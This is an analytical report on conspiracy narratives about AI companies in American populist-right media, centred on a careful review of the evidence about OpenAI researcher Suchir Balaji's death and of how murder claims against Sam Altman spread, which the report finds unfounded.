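# Conspiracy narratives about AI companies in populist-right media and the risks for AI safety advocates

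## What counts as a conspiracy narrative, and who tells them about AI companies?

Several shows and websites on the American populist right, which sets ordinary citizens against elites, tell stories in which artificial intelligence (AI) companies secretly do grave harm. In one story, a company has a whistleblower killed. In others, AI is part of a plan to rule the world, or the companies hide their real reasons for building it. Complaints based on court filings and testimony about the same companies circulate alongside these stories.

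On 10 September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, whether the former OpenAI researcher Suchir Balaji had died by suicide. Altman answered that it looked like a suicide, but Carlson told him that Balaji was "definitely murdered, I think". *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2025) reported that San Francisco police and the medical examiner had already ruled out foul play. Balaji had also publicly accused OpenAI of copyright violations. His complaint and Carlson's accusation both concern Balaji and OpenAI, but they need quite different evidence, so a listener who accepts or rejects them together can easily go wrong.

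### The terms

In *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, Cassam (2023) defines a conspiracy as a few people cooperating in secret on something illegal or harmful. Cassam's example is the plot by Guy Fawkes and his confederates to blow up the English Parliament in 1605.

"Conspiracy theory" is harder to define. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999), which helped start the modern philosophical debate, defines it as a proposed explanation of a historical event by the causal agency of a small group acting in secret. By that definition, the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a conspiracy theory, because al-Qaeda planned them in secret. *Conspiracy Theories*, by the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009), adds that the plotters are powerful people who try to conceal their role. In everyday speech, calling something "just a conspiracy theory" also implies that no sensible person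 needs to look into it.

This report uses the more neutral term *conspiracy narrative* for a story that explains events by a group's secret, harmful plan, whether or not the story is true. The story that White House men were behind the bugging of the Democrats' offices at the Watergate was one, and it was true. An *unfounded claim* is one that the available evidence does not adequately support, which doesn't mean that it has been disproved. An unfounded belief can even be true, as in Sunstein and Vermeule's example of a person who correctly believes that there are fires inside the earth, but because the god Vulcan said so in a dream. An *accountability concern* is a complaint about a company's conduct that a reader can check against documents, testimony or court records.

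### As a class or one by one

Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion simply for being conspiracy theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* uses the term "generalists" for those who think they do and "particularists" for those who think each theory has to be judged on its own evidence.

In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, Pigden makes the particularist case from history. He argues that anyone who accepts ordinary history already believes a great many conspiracy theories, because coups, bribery and price-fixing all need secret planning. Under a rule against believing such theories, we could accept that large quantities of gunpowder lay in the cellars of Parliament in 1605 but not that Fawkes and his friends put it there. Pigden grants that most conspiracy theories are probably false, since most theories of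 any kind are. But generalists need to show that explanations involving a plot are much more likely to be false than rival explanations of the same events, and Pigden thinks the historical record refutes this. Politicians may also escape investigation if they can dismiss an allegation by calling it a conspiracy theory.

Cassam replies that this neutral definition misses what worries people. The theories that people usually call conspiracy theories are speculative, contrary to received opinion, convoluted, amateurish and "self-sealing", meaning that believers reinterpret contrary evidence as the plotters' work. The typical theorist relies on a collection of oddities rather than a well-placed source like the one the Watergate reporters had. Cassam argued in an earlier book, *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), that such theories are propaganda whose function is to promote a political agenda. The hardest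 case for the particularist is the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a 1903 forgery about a supposed Jewish plan for world domination. Cassam says that weighing it on its merits misses its purpose, which was to incite violence against Jews.

Keeley lists five marks of what he calls unwarranted conspiracy theories: they contradict an official account, attribute evil intentions, tie together unrelated events, assume well-guarded secrets and rely on stray facts that the official account omits or conflicts with. He notes that Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly funded Nicaraguan rebels, have all five, so no checklist separates good theories from bad ones in advance. Sunstein and Vermeule also concede that some conspiracy theories are true, and confine their argument to those that are false, harmful and unjustified. They attribute belief in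 these theories more to a "crippled epistemology", meaning a shortage of sources, than to mental illness. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, objects that their argument depends on shifting between different meanings of "conspiracy theory". The objection has some practical weight because Sunstein and Vermeule want governments to consider "cognitive infiltration" of extremist groups, and a loose definition would expose people who make true accusations to the same treatment.

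Generalists and particularists disagree less than their names suggest. Cassam says an initial suspicion of all conspiracy theories is compatible with examining them case by case. Dentith (2022), a particularist, allows in *Suspicious conspiracy theories* that certain features justify a "weak" suspicion, which is enough for a busy person to give a theory low priority but never enough to show that it is false. Thorpe and Kallestrup argue in *Genuine Generalism* that the current disagreement is merely verbal, since each side is right about what it means by "conspiracy theory", but they then revive a substantive version of the disagreement. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, defends a middle position on which four features count against any theory that has them, and argues that particularism conflicts even with that.

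Stories about AI companies need judging one by one, whichever camp is right about conspiracy theories in general. They mix accountability concerns with unfounded claims, and dismissing them all would give the companies an excuse to ignore the concerns. Some also accuse living people of crimes. Whether a particular person is guilty has to be settled by findings about that case, because it doesn't follow from the general observation that such stories are usually false or that corporations sometimes lie. Cassam's warning still applies to stories about "globalists", a hostile label for elites who supposedly serve a world order instead of their own nation. The label has a history of antisemitic use, and the old plot's record counts against a story that merely adds AI executives to it. Dentith calls such stories recurrent narratives and thinks they deserve a fresh look only when they include new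 evidence or arguments.

### Four questions

1. What is documented?
2. What is inferred?
3. How many people would have to keep the secret?
4. What finding would count against the claim?

Conspiracy narratives get much of their force from stray facts, which is why it matters to separate the record from the inference. Keeley calls these facts "errant data". Some are merely unexplained by the official account, while others would contradict it if they were true. Neither kind is enough on its own to refute an account, since some of the data in any large body of evidence are wrong. Rival theories have errant data too, so a fair comparison counts them on both sides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the official account of President Kennedy's assassination does not explain why some witnesses heard more than three shots, and that some theories blaming the US government for the 2001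 attacks cannot explain the video in which Osama bin Laden claimed responsibility.

Some conspiracy narratives offer no evidence from which to infer anything. Cassam takes up the idea of "conspiracy without the theory", which the political scientists Russell Muirhead and Nancy Rosenblum use for bare assertion and innuendo, spread by repetition. For these narratives the test ends at its first question, because a claim made without evidence is unfounded and critics are not obliged to refute it.

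Counting the secret-keepers follows from Keeley's main argument. When investigators look for a plot and find none, a believer has to suppose that the investigators joined it, and then that the reporters who checked the investigators did too. Each addition makes the theory less credible, and the believer ends up distrusting the institutions that supply evidence about anything. A 2016 simulation study by Grimes, cited in the encyclopedia, found that plots with a thousand or more participants are unlikely to stay secret. Dentith has criticised the use of such results, because when an institution takes part in a plot, usually only a few of its members know. The count should therefore include only those who would have to know. Their incentives to talk also matter. Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members would risk little and gain much by betraying it, and a defectible plot from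 which nobody has defected is doubtful. Dentith adds that the risks of talking can change when the government changes, and that some plotters threaten their own side.

The last question is a weaker test than the scientific requirement that a theory be falsifiable. Keeley rightly rejects that requirement here because conspirators, unlike neutrinos, may try to avoid detection, as Richard Nixon did. An investigator who dropped the Watergate story in 1972 after the first failed test would have dropped a true story. It is still fair to ask narrators to name a finding that would lower their confidence, because if every possible finding raises it, their confidence does not depend on what the evidence shows.

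Keeley's own example, the Oklahoma City bombing, shows the test in use. The documented facts are that a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in April 1995, killing 168 people, and that a jury later convicted Timothy McVeigh. A popular theory held that the federal firearms bureau had known of the plot, failed to stop it and covered up its failure. Proponents inferred this from early news reports of a warning and from a claim that none of the bureau's staff were in the building. The bureau denied any forewarning. At first, the theory required only some agents and their superiors to keep quiet. Once the FBI had investigated without reporting any such conspiracy, the theory required FBI staff to be keeping the secret too, and then journalists. By that stage, it is hard to say what finding its defenders would have accepted against it. Still, an unfounded claim can acquire evidence later, and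 Dentith thinks Keeley, writing only four years after the bombing, may have given up on the theory too soon.

### The outlets

AI companies are easy to portray as conspirators. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), by the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung, gives two main reasons: people cannot see how AI systems reach their answers, and most developers are large technology companies, which many people already distrust.

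Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist in the White House, hosts *War Room*. Salon reported in June 2025 that he had told the show's audience about "four horsemen of the apocalypse", naming Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and had accused the people building AI of pursuing eternal life, money and power. Joe Allen, a conservative writer on transhumanism (the project of surpassing human limits through technology), told Salon that Bannon did not mean the horsemen literally, but meant his talk of blasphemy more literally. Much of this falls outside the definition of a conspiracy narrative, which requires a secret, because Bannon is condemning people for ambitions that they announce in public.

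Tucker Carlson started *The Tucker Carlson Show*, a long-form interview programme, after leaving Fox News. He puts accusations to guests and also gives the accusers airtime, so audiences hear the claims in conversation, with little of the checking that a news report would require.

Blaze Media, the conservative company that grew out of Glenn Beck's network, does not take a single position on AI. Its 2026 magazine feature *Silicon Rebellion* treats Bannon's revolt against the "tech bros" with evident sympathy. But the feature's author, who co-founded an AI company, calls the complaint that data centres are draining the nation's water "essentially fake" and puts data centres' share of American freshwater consumption at about 0.2 per cent. Breitbart is a populist news site that Bannon ran before joining Trump's 2016 campaign.

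Alex Jones's Infowars has the worst record of the five. Jones told audiences that the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School was staged, and courts in Connecticut and Texas held him liable for defaming the victims' families. Allen placed Jones on the fringe of the right's debate about AI, among those who take the "singularity" "entirely too seriously". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself beyond human control.

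### The split on the right

Republicans disagree about the AI industry. In January 2026 Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, White House correspondent for the conservative Daily Signal, told Steve Bannon on his programme that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention (summarised in Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen leads the "tech accelerationists", who want faster development. The other three coalitions oppose them. Populists worry about jobs, national-security conservatives about China, and pro-family groups about faked pornography and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. Bannon called it the "most vicious and probably most important fight" he had seen in Washington. Mitchell's account suited him because it united three camps against the accelerationists.

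The division also exists outside *War Room*, though. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Salon reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn opposed the moratorium, as did Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, though only after she had voted for the bill. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In a Pew survey cited by Salon, 56 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats were concerned that regulation of AI would not go far enough. Hostility to the companies is thus common among Republican voters, and most of those who feel it do not need a secret plot to explain it.

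Personal rivalry is also part of the quarrel. Bannon has urged Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and Salon suggested that AI might be another part of Bannon and Musk's struggle for influence. According to Blaze Media, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel think of themselves as opponents of Big Tech. Populists usually ignore that distinction when they speak of "tech oligarchs".

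### Safety advocates and effective altruism

AI safety advocates campaign for limits or safeguards on advanced AI because of the severe harm it could do. Some want outside testing and legal duties for developers. Others want a halt, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a machine far more capable than people would probably destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing its own goal. Opponents call people with such fears "doomers", a mostly hostile word. Many advocates have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with evidence and reason. EA donors fund much AI safety research and campaigning, and some of Anthropic's early investors also came from the movement. Yudkowsky and Soares are atheists and have little in common with Bannon's audience, but when Bannon warns that "we are summoning the demon",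 a phrase Musk used in 2014, Blaze Media's writer thinks he means the threat they describe. The writer also accuses the big AI companies of seeking "regulatory capture", rules that entrench them against smaller rivals, and sees their public warnings about AI as part of that effort.

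## What does the evidence show about the death of Suchir Balaji?

Suchir Balaji joined OpenAI as a researcher straight from the University of California, Berkeley, and left in August 2024 after about four years. His job included gathering the internet data that the company used to train GPT-4, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Friends interviewed for *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025) thought he had grown disillusioned slowly, partly because he felt OpenAI cared too much about selling software and too little about research. They did not remember him raising copyright. On 23 October, however, the New York Times published an interview in which he accused the company of breaking copyright law. Police found him dead in his San Francisco apartment on 26 November, five days after his twenty-sixth birthday.

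Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour to reach a trained counsellor.

### His place in the New York Times lawsuit

A court filing makes the timing look more suspicious. The Times was suing OpenAI for training its models on millions of the newspaper's articles without permission. On 18 November, eight days before police found Balaji, the newspaper's lawyers named him among several people who might have relevant documents. Some of the others were also current or former OpenAI employees.

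Lawyers in American civil cases draw up such lists because each side can ask for a search of the files of people likely to hold useful emails, notes or data. A person can be on the list without having secret evidence or being central to the case. Later accounts made Balaji's role sound larger. NewsNation's *Family of dead AI whistleblower Suchir Balaji speaks out* called him a "key witness", and Kowatek's *Death of OpenAI whistleblower deemed suicide in new autopsy report* quoted the phrase "unique and relevant documents", which is one side's description of files it hoped to use. Any copies on OpenAI's own systems would have remained after his death.

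Balaji had said that he would testify. But Garfinkle and Schwartz noted that he had not disclosed any previously unknown inside information, which is why some people objected to calling him a "whistleblower". Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property attorney, told them that the newspaper would probably have used Balaji's testimony "for color" in its case to a jury. Balaji had already made his argument publicly, in the interview and in an essay on his website.

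Balaji may still have known something he had told nobody. His parents think so, and told NewsNation that he was killed because he "knew too much" about the development of AI. But the claim that he was silenced as a witness depends on what he had left to say, and nobody has shown what that was.

### What the police and the medical examiner found

A medical examiner is the public official who determines the cause of a death and its manner, which can be natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. The San Francisco Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's *Cause and Manner of Death Report* (2025), released on 14 February 2025, lists the cause of Balaji's death as a gunshot wound and the manner as suicide. The office and the police released a joint letter the same day.

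Balaji lived alone on the fourth floor. His apartment had one door, and its deadbolt was engaged when the building manager, paramedics and police went in. The windows opened only about four inches. Investigators saw no sign of forced entry and no disturbance inside, and they found a key that fitted the door. Balaji had bought and registered the gun on 4 January 2024. Police told the examiner's office that the bullet came from that gun, that his DNA was on it, and that there was gunshot residue on both his hands.

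The joint letter also cited the building's security cameras and electronic key fob logs, which showed nobody else entering the apartment in the period when Balaji died, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Whistleblower's Death Ruled a Suicide by Autopsy Report* (2025). Police chief Bill Scott wrote that the facts together "support that Mr Balaji was alone at the time of the incident".

The locked door and the entry records are the core of the official case. A killer would have needed a way to leave the apartment with its deadbolt engaged, and to come and go without appearing on the cameras or in the fob log. The DNA, gunshot residue and computer searches are much weaker evidence. Balaji's DNA would probably be on his own gun however he died, and residue can settle on anyone close to a shot. The examiner's investigator noted recent searches about brain anatomy on his computer, but he had reportedly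 been planning a nonprofit that combined machine learning with neuroscience, which could explain them.

The date of the gun purchase is weak evidence either way. Balaji bought the gun seven months before he left OpenAI and more than ten months before he died. *The Suchir Balaji Autopsy Report came out recently*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called the official report "quite compelling evidence it was a suicide" and prompted some surprise that he had bought the gun so early. But people who own guns for other reasons also die by suicide, and one friend told Garfinkle and Schwartz that others in their circle kept firearms for recreation and self-defence.

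The official autopsy was only partial. The examiner scanned the head and body, inspected the outside of the body and made a few incisions, but deferred the rest of the internal examination. The examiner's report gives the date of death as 26 November, which is the day police found him. He may have died days earlier, because he last texted his mother on 22 November and his body was moderately decomposed when it was examined. The camera and fob records therefore have to cover the whole period from 22 to 26 November to show that he was alone.

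The two agencies also worded their conclusions differently in the letter, which *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) quoted at length. The examiner's office had found no evidence for any manner of death other than suicide, while the police wrote that there was "insufficient evidence" to find a homicide. The police wording suggests that investigators looked for signs of a crime and did not find them, and it leaves room for new evidence.

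### The family's objections

Balaji's parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, reject the finding. In mid-December 2024 they had the forensic pathologist Joseph Cohen perform a private autopsy. They later sent photographs to Dinesh Rao, a former chief forensic pathologist at Jamaica's Ministry of National Security, and hired consultants on bloodstains, firearms and toxicology. Some of their objections are much stronger than others.

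Accounts of Balaji's mood before his death differ. Ramarao last saw her son on 7 November, when they went hiking and talked about his career. She told Garfinkle and Schwartz that he was proud of what he was doing. His father spoke to him briefly on 22 November and thought he sounded normal. Two friends, one of whom had just been on a three-night hike with him on Catalina Island, noticed nothing wrong, and the group was planning a trip to Alaska. But in the medical examiner's public report, an investigator recorded Ramarao as saying that her son had been under significant stress, had quit his job and was looking for another, although to her knowledge he had never spoken of suicide or attempted it.

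Nobody has shown what Balaji was feeling in his last days. If the family is right about his mood, suicide is more surprising, but people can hide despair from those closest to them. One of the friends said that "you can never really tell with these sorts of things". Daren Firestone, a lawyer who works with whistleblowers, said that they often feel isolated and under pressure, but he was speaking of whistleblowers in general, not of Balaji.

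Ramarao cites the absence of a note as a reason for disbelieving the finding of suicide, according to OrissaPOST. The official list of items secured at the scene contains no note, so both sides appear to agree that there wasn't one. Its absence proves very little because, as Lichtenberg and Roytburg pointed out, most people who die by suicide do not leave a note.

**Blood patterns.** In December 2024 Ramarao wrote on X that the apartment had been "ransacked" and that blood spots suggested someone had hit her son in the bathroom. Futurism's *Grief and Justice* reported the posts. Rao's 28-page report described blood spatter that seemed inconsistent with suicide. If an expert could show that Balaji bled from an earlier injury or in a struggle, that would be serious evidence of an attack.

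However, Rao had never visited the apartment and was working from photographs Ramarao sent him. By the time Ramarao could go in, the building manager, paramedics and police had all been there, so the disorder she saw may not have been there when her son died. Body-camera video is better evidence because it shows the rooms as officers found them. The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, obtained the consultants' reports and compared them with that video and the building's records. Hoodline's *New Evidence Rattles OpenAI Whistleblower Death Story In San Francisco* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the investigation, reported that blood was largely confined to the bathroom and that the records did not support many of the family's key claims. The family's reviews have circulated online, but the video needed to check them is known mainly through the Standard's description.

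When Balaji's parents announced the private autopsy, they said it showed a shot to the back of the head, from an angle at which their son could not have fired it. They did not provide a copy. Their later lawsuit contradicts that description, because it says Cohen found that the bullet entered from the front, as the official report does. Futurism's *Talking Wounded* reports from the suit that Cohen found a downward, slightly left-to-right path, which he considered unusual for a suicide. The official report also describes a path running from front to back and downward, and its measurements show a left-to-right drift of about half a centimetre. The two pathologists therefore seem to agree about the bullet's path but disagree about what it implies.

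According to the suit, as quoted by Fox News, Cohen called the wound "atypical and uncommon in suicides". Such a wound can still occur in a suicide, and the relevant comparison is with how often the same bullet path occurs in homicides. By September 2025 Ramarao was making a much stronger claim than the one attributed to Cohen, telling Diya TV that the path made suicide physically "impossible", as NDTV reported. Cohen did not respond when Garfinkle and Schwartz asked him for comment.

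The family's lawyer said of the private autopsy that he "would not characterize it as conclusively proving murder". KQED reported that the parents have said they believe there was foul play. The lawyer's statement does not contradict theirs, because he was speaking only about what the autopsy proves.

Cohen also reported a bruise on the back of the head, and Balaji's parents suggest in their lawsuit that someone may have struck him before he was shot. This is potentially the most important objection, because a blow from another person would contradict the official account. According to India Currents, the joint letter described no injuries or bruises apart from the gunshot wound, so the two examinations disagree about whether there was a bruise.

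The examiner performed only a partial autopsy, and a fuller internal examination might have settled whether there was a bruise under the scalp. Cohen saw the body about three weeks after the death, when decomposition could have made a bruise harder to identify. Even a genuine bruise would not establish an attack, because investigators found Balaji lying on his back on the bathroom floor, and he may have hit his head as he fell. To support the family's theory, a pathologist would need to show that the injury came before the shot and that a fall could not explain it. Outside experts cannot judge whether Cohen showed this without his full report and photographs.

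**Toxicology.** The examiner's laboratory found alcohol, amphetamine and GHB, a sedative that people take recreationally and that criminals sometimes use to incapacitate victims. A toxicologist consulting for the family commented on the GHB. The result is difficult to read as evidence that someone else drugged Balaji. The laboratory can report GHB in blood from 5,000 nanograms per millilitre, but in post-mortem cases it does so only above 50,000. Balaji's two approximate readings were 67,000 and 54,000, not far above that higher limit. The examiner also qualified the result as found "in the setting of moderate postmortem decomposition". The published figures do not show whether he took the drug, whether someone gave it to him, or how much decomposition affected the readings.

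The amphetamine is a smaller unanswered question. Investigators found no medications in the apartment, and the examiner's report gives no source for the drug. The drug's presence is one of Keeley's "errant data", but it does not conflict with a suicide.

Rao noticed hair in the photographs that did not seem to be Balaji's, and after the official report came out the family was having a sample tested, according to Futurism. If the hair came from another person, a visitor might have left it in the apartment, perhaps months earlier. It would be important if it belonged to someone with no ordinary reason to have been there.

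The parents also dispute the camera evidence. In February 2025, Ramarao wrote that police had never collected the leasing office's footage, according to The Week (2025), and she has alleged that someone cut the wires of a security camera. Police say video and fob records showed no other visitor. According to Hoodline, the Standard's reporters examined surveillance and fob data and also found no indication that anyone else had entered. If some footage is missing, the official claim that Balaji was alone is weaker, although the fob log and the deadbolt would still support it. If the wires were cut shortly before the death, that would be much more significant, but showing this would require a technician's report or a maintenance record.

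### How the authorities treated the family

Much of the suspicion began before anyone had seen an autopsy. Ramarao waited for hours outside the building on 26 November while police investigated. She told Sampath (2025), in *What Really Happened to Suchir Balaji?*, that she realised what had happened only when a white van arrived at 3.20 pm. Officials called the death a suicide within about 40 minutes, but the examination of the body did not begin until 8.45 the next morning.

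According to the parents' suit, no officer or examiner asked Balaji's mother anything about her son, even after she told them he had been a whistleblower. An official gave her her son's keys and told her she should not see his body, because the bullet had gone through his eye and "destroyed" his face. Cohen found that this description of the injury was apparently untrue, and it does not match the official description of the wound.

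The examiner's report contradicts the account of Balaji's mother in other ways. It contains the summary of her remarks about her son's stress, which must have come from someone who spoke to her or to a person who had. It also lists "visual confirmation by his mother at the scene" among the means of identifying him. She may have been shown a photograph, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. The report also gives two different numbers for his apartment. This is probably a clerical error and has no bearing on how he died, but a report meant to reassure a family that already distrusted the examiner should not contain it.

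The police were also unclear about whether they were still investigating. The parents say officials informally told their lawyers that detectives had reopened the case to look at the building's video and then closed it again, but the department told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the case had been open since the beginning. The police had never called one friend who wanted a more thorough investigation. The toxicology report was ready on 24 December, but the examiner's office did not release the full report until 14 February. During those seven weeks, the public had little official detail to compare with the family's account.

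### The records suit

On 31 January 2025 the parents sued the city and county of San Francisco for records of the death. They accused the authorities of breaking public records laws by refusing their requests, and KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower sue San Francisco over son's unexpected death* quotes their complaint of being "stymied at every turn". Two weeks later the city released the examiner's report and the joint letter, and the police closed the case.

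As of late 2026, it is unclear whether a judge has since ruled on the suit or the two sides have ended it. If the parents win, they could obtain police records, video or other documents that help answer their questions. A win would not be a finding of homicide, because the case is about access to records.

Balaji's parents have continued their own inquiry. ABC7 News reported in *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling* that they had hired a former FBI agent as a private investigator and had attended the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI in Oakland, both to support Musk and to draw attention to their son's case. Ramarao said her first aim was "Proving that it was a homicide" and her second was to bring whoever was responsible to justice. In early 2025, the FBI would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

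### Doubt, belief and accusation

Doubting the investigation is reasonable. The examiner chose a partial autopsy for a death that was bound to attract questions, officials gave Balaji's mother a description of his injuries that appears to have been false, and the police did not clearly explain what they were doing. A person can criticize the authorities for all of this and still accept their conclusion. In early 2025, before the official report came out, two of Balaji's friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that they had no opinion about what had happened but wanted a more thorough inquiry.

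Concluding that someone killed him requires much more evidence. That evidence must be about this death in particular, and it must explain the locked door, the entry records and the use of his own gun. A killing would not necessarily have required a large plot, since investigators could have missed the crime without helping to hide it. But the family's strongest points, the bruise and the unusual path, are both compatible with suicide, and when the Standard checked the family's claims about the blood against the video, the video did not support them. On the public evidence, suicide is by far the best-supported explanation, and the claim of homicide is unfounded. That could change if, for example, the building's logs showed an unexplained visitor, or if independent pathologists reviewed Cohen's material and agreed that Balaji had been struck before the shot.

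No published evidence connects Sam Altman, OpenAI or anyone else with Balaji's death, which the police and the medical examiner found to be a suicide. Even proof of a homicide would not show who did it. Soon after the death, Ramarao told reporters that she was not "pointing fingers" at OpenAI. Two months after the death, she described herself to India Currents as a grieving mother resolved "to punish and get justice for her son", but that phrase does not identify a culprit. Family statements also mention long-standing threats over his whistleblowing. Messages or police complaints could confirm these threats, if such records exist, although Ramarao recalled of their last meeting that "There was no fear". Balaji's dispute with OpenAI might suggest a motive to someone who already believed that he had been killed, but it is not evidence that he was.

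## How did the murder claim reach national audiences?

National news outlets first reported Balaji's death in mid-December 2024, more than two weeks after police found him, and they reported it as a suicide. *OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco apartment* (Ma, 2024) quoted OpenAI as saying it was "devastated".

Balaji's parents soon disputed the finding. On 29 December Ramarao wrote on X that the death was a "cold blooded" murder which the authorities had declared a suicide, and demanded an FBI investigation. Garfinkle and Schwartz reported that the post received nearly three million views and that Elon Musk replied, "This doesn't seem like a suicide." Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2018 and now runs a competitor. He offered only an impression, but readers had little evidence to weigh against it because the medical examiner had so far announced a preliminary finding of suicide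 without details.

The story was already international. Firstpost reported that George Webb, a self-described investigative journalist, toured the apartment with Balaji's parents at the end of December and told the Indian channel CNN-News18 that a single person had murdered their son. In early January, KQED reported that the parents were on calls and video chats with media from around the world at all hours.

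The police had found no evidence of foul play, but Ramarao suspected something much larger than a lone killer. "It could be a group of people involved, a group of companies," she told the San Francisco Standard that month, in an interview quoted in The Daily Beast's *Tucker Carlson Asks CEO If He Ordered Employee's Murder*. Al-Sibai reported in *Parents of Dead OpenAI Whistleblower Say They Believe He Was Murdered* that she also accused the media and local government. People who believed Balaji was murdered therefore disagreed about whether one person or hundreds knew the secret.

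### January 2025: Carlson, Khanna and Fielder

In mid-January Carlson released an hour-long interview with Ramarao on The Tucker Carlson Show, in which she called her son a martyr and said he had "lost his life for a cause." Carlson titled the episode *Mother of Likely Murdered OpenAI Whistleblower Reveals All*, but the description beneath the title drops the "likely" and reads, "Crime scene photos clearly show a murder."

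The Star's *OpenAI whistleblower's death fuels 'conspiracy theory' boosted by Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson* (2025) reported that within hours a computer scientist from Turkey told 35,000 followers that it "looks like" OpenAI had murdered Balaji. The next day Musk reposted to his 213 million followers a clip of the interview from an account whose owner had written that Balaji "was murdered". He also shared a clip of Ramarao talking about Altman. In about a day, some people sharing the story had dropped the "likely" and others had named a culprit. Officials had published nothing new in that time, and the preliminary finding was still suicide.

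Ramarao also told Carlson that she had not heard back from Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress. Carlson picked up his phone on camera and said he was texting Khanna. Within about a day, Khanna had called for a "full and transparent" investigation. Rodgers' *Congressman Ro Khanna calls for 'full and transparent' investigation* described the call as part of an apparent exchange with Ramarao on X. *Congressman Ro Khanna Calls for FBI Investigation Into OpenAI Whistleblower's Death*, in AsAmNews, an outlet for Asian American readers, and *Congressman Ro Khanna Wants FBI to do 'Full and Transparent' Investigation*, in American Kahani, an outlet for Indian American readers, reported that he wanted the FBI to investigate. Khanna later told Garfinkle and Schwartz that Ramarao had given him information that "inspired me to speak out", and that the family deserved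 answers. Jackie Fielder, a Democrat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, said she was "concerned" about the circumstances of the death.

A politician of either party could defend these statements, because the police and the medical examiner had announced a conclusion and withheld the evidence needed to check it. Khanna asked for an FBI inquiry as well as documents. Such an inquiry makes sense only if local police might have missed a crime, and he cited the family's "very serious concerns about foul play." But he did not say that anyone had killed Balaji, which would have meant claiming to know already what an investigation would find.

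On 16 January, OpenAI wrote on X that it had offered to help the police. It also told reporters that law enforcement were "the right authorities" to handle the matter.

Ramarao herself sometimes combined the request for records with the accusation. On 1 February, the day after she and her husband sued for the records, she wrote in a post reproduced by SFist (2025) that they had sued the police "for cover up of death". She tagged Musk, Carlson's network and Kash Patel, then Donald Trump's nominee to run the FBI. She argued that withholding the truth "makes it evident that there is foul play". But police often withhold files while a case is open, so withholding a file does not show what it contains.

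By then an anonymous person had also launched a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token that people trade because of a joke or a news story, allegedly to raise money for the parents' legal effort. Garfinkle and Schwartz, who reported this, did not say whether the parents had received any of the money.

### Carlson's interview with Altman

The official report came out on 14 February and confirmed the finding of suicide. Carlson's interview with Altman appeared seven months later, on 10 September. The part about Balaji took about five minutes. Pirate Wires (2025), a technology publication, called it a "sidebar" in a larger conversation but also a large part of why the interview went viral.

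In the unofficial transcript published by The Singju Post, the murder claim comes up during a discussion of copyright. Carlson asked whether OpenAI had ever used copyrighted material without paying for it. Altman gave a partial answer, saying that the company trained its models on publicly available information and was cautious about what ChatGPT would reproduce. Carlson then mentioned a programmer who had accused OpenAI of stealing people's work, "and then he wound up murdered. What was that?" Because Carlson presented the murder as fact, Altman had to dispute it before he could say anything else. They moved on to Musk without returning to copyright, so Balaji's own complaint, which a court could test, served only to introduce the claim that he was murdered.

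Altman replied that Balaji had died by suicide, and Carlson asked why he thought so. Altman mentioned who owned the gun and said that he had read the whole medical record. Carlson answered that Balaji was "definitely murdered". Lichtenberg and Roytburg attach the words "I think" to that claim, while The Singju Post's transcriber attaches them to the next one, that there were signs of a struggle. Carlson's view is clear in either version, because he went on to say that Balaji "was clearly killed by somebody" and called this his objective conclusion. His reasons included cut camera wires, a recent takeaway order, the lack of a note and blood in more than one room. Police video showed blood mostly in the bathroom.

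Carlson then told Altman: "And his mother claims he was murdered on your orders." Altman asked whether he believed that. "Well, I'm asking," Carlson said, although he had made a statement. Altman pointed this out and repeated his question. Carlson said it was "worth looking into" and that he had no idea whether Balaji's accusations against the company were true. No published evidence connects Altman with the death, which the police and the medical examiner found to be a suicide.

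By attributing the charge to Ramarao, Carlson could put it to Altman without having to support it. The charge was also more specific than her earlier remarks to reporters. She had spoken of a possible group of companies and, shortly after the death, had said she was not "pointing fingers" at OpenAI. She may have said more to Carlson in private, since he told Altman that he had spoken to her at great length. But an interviewer who repeats an accusation of murder still has to ask what the accuser knows, and Carlson gave Altman no evidence that anyone had ordered a killing.

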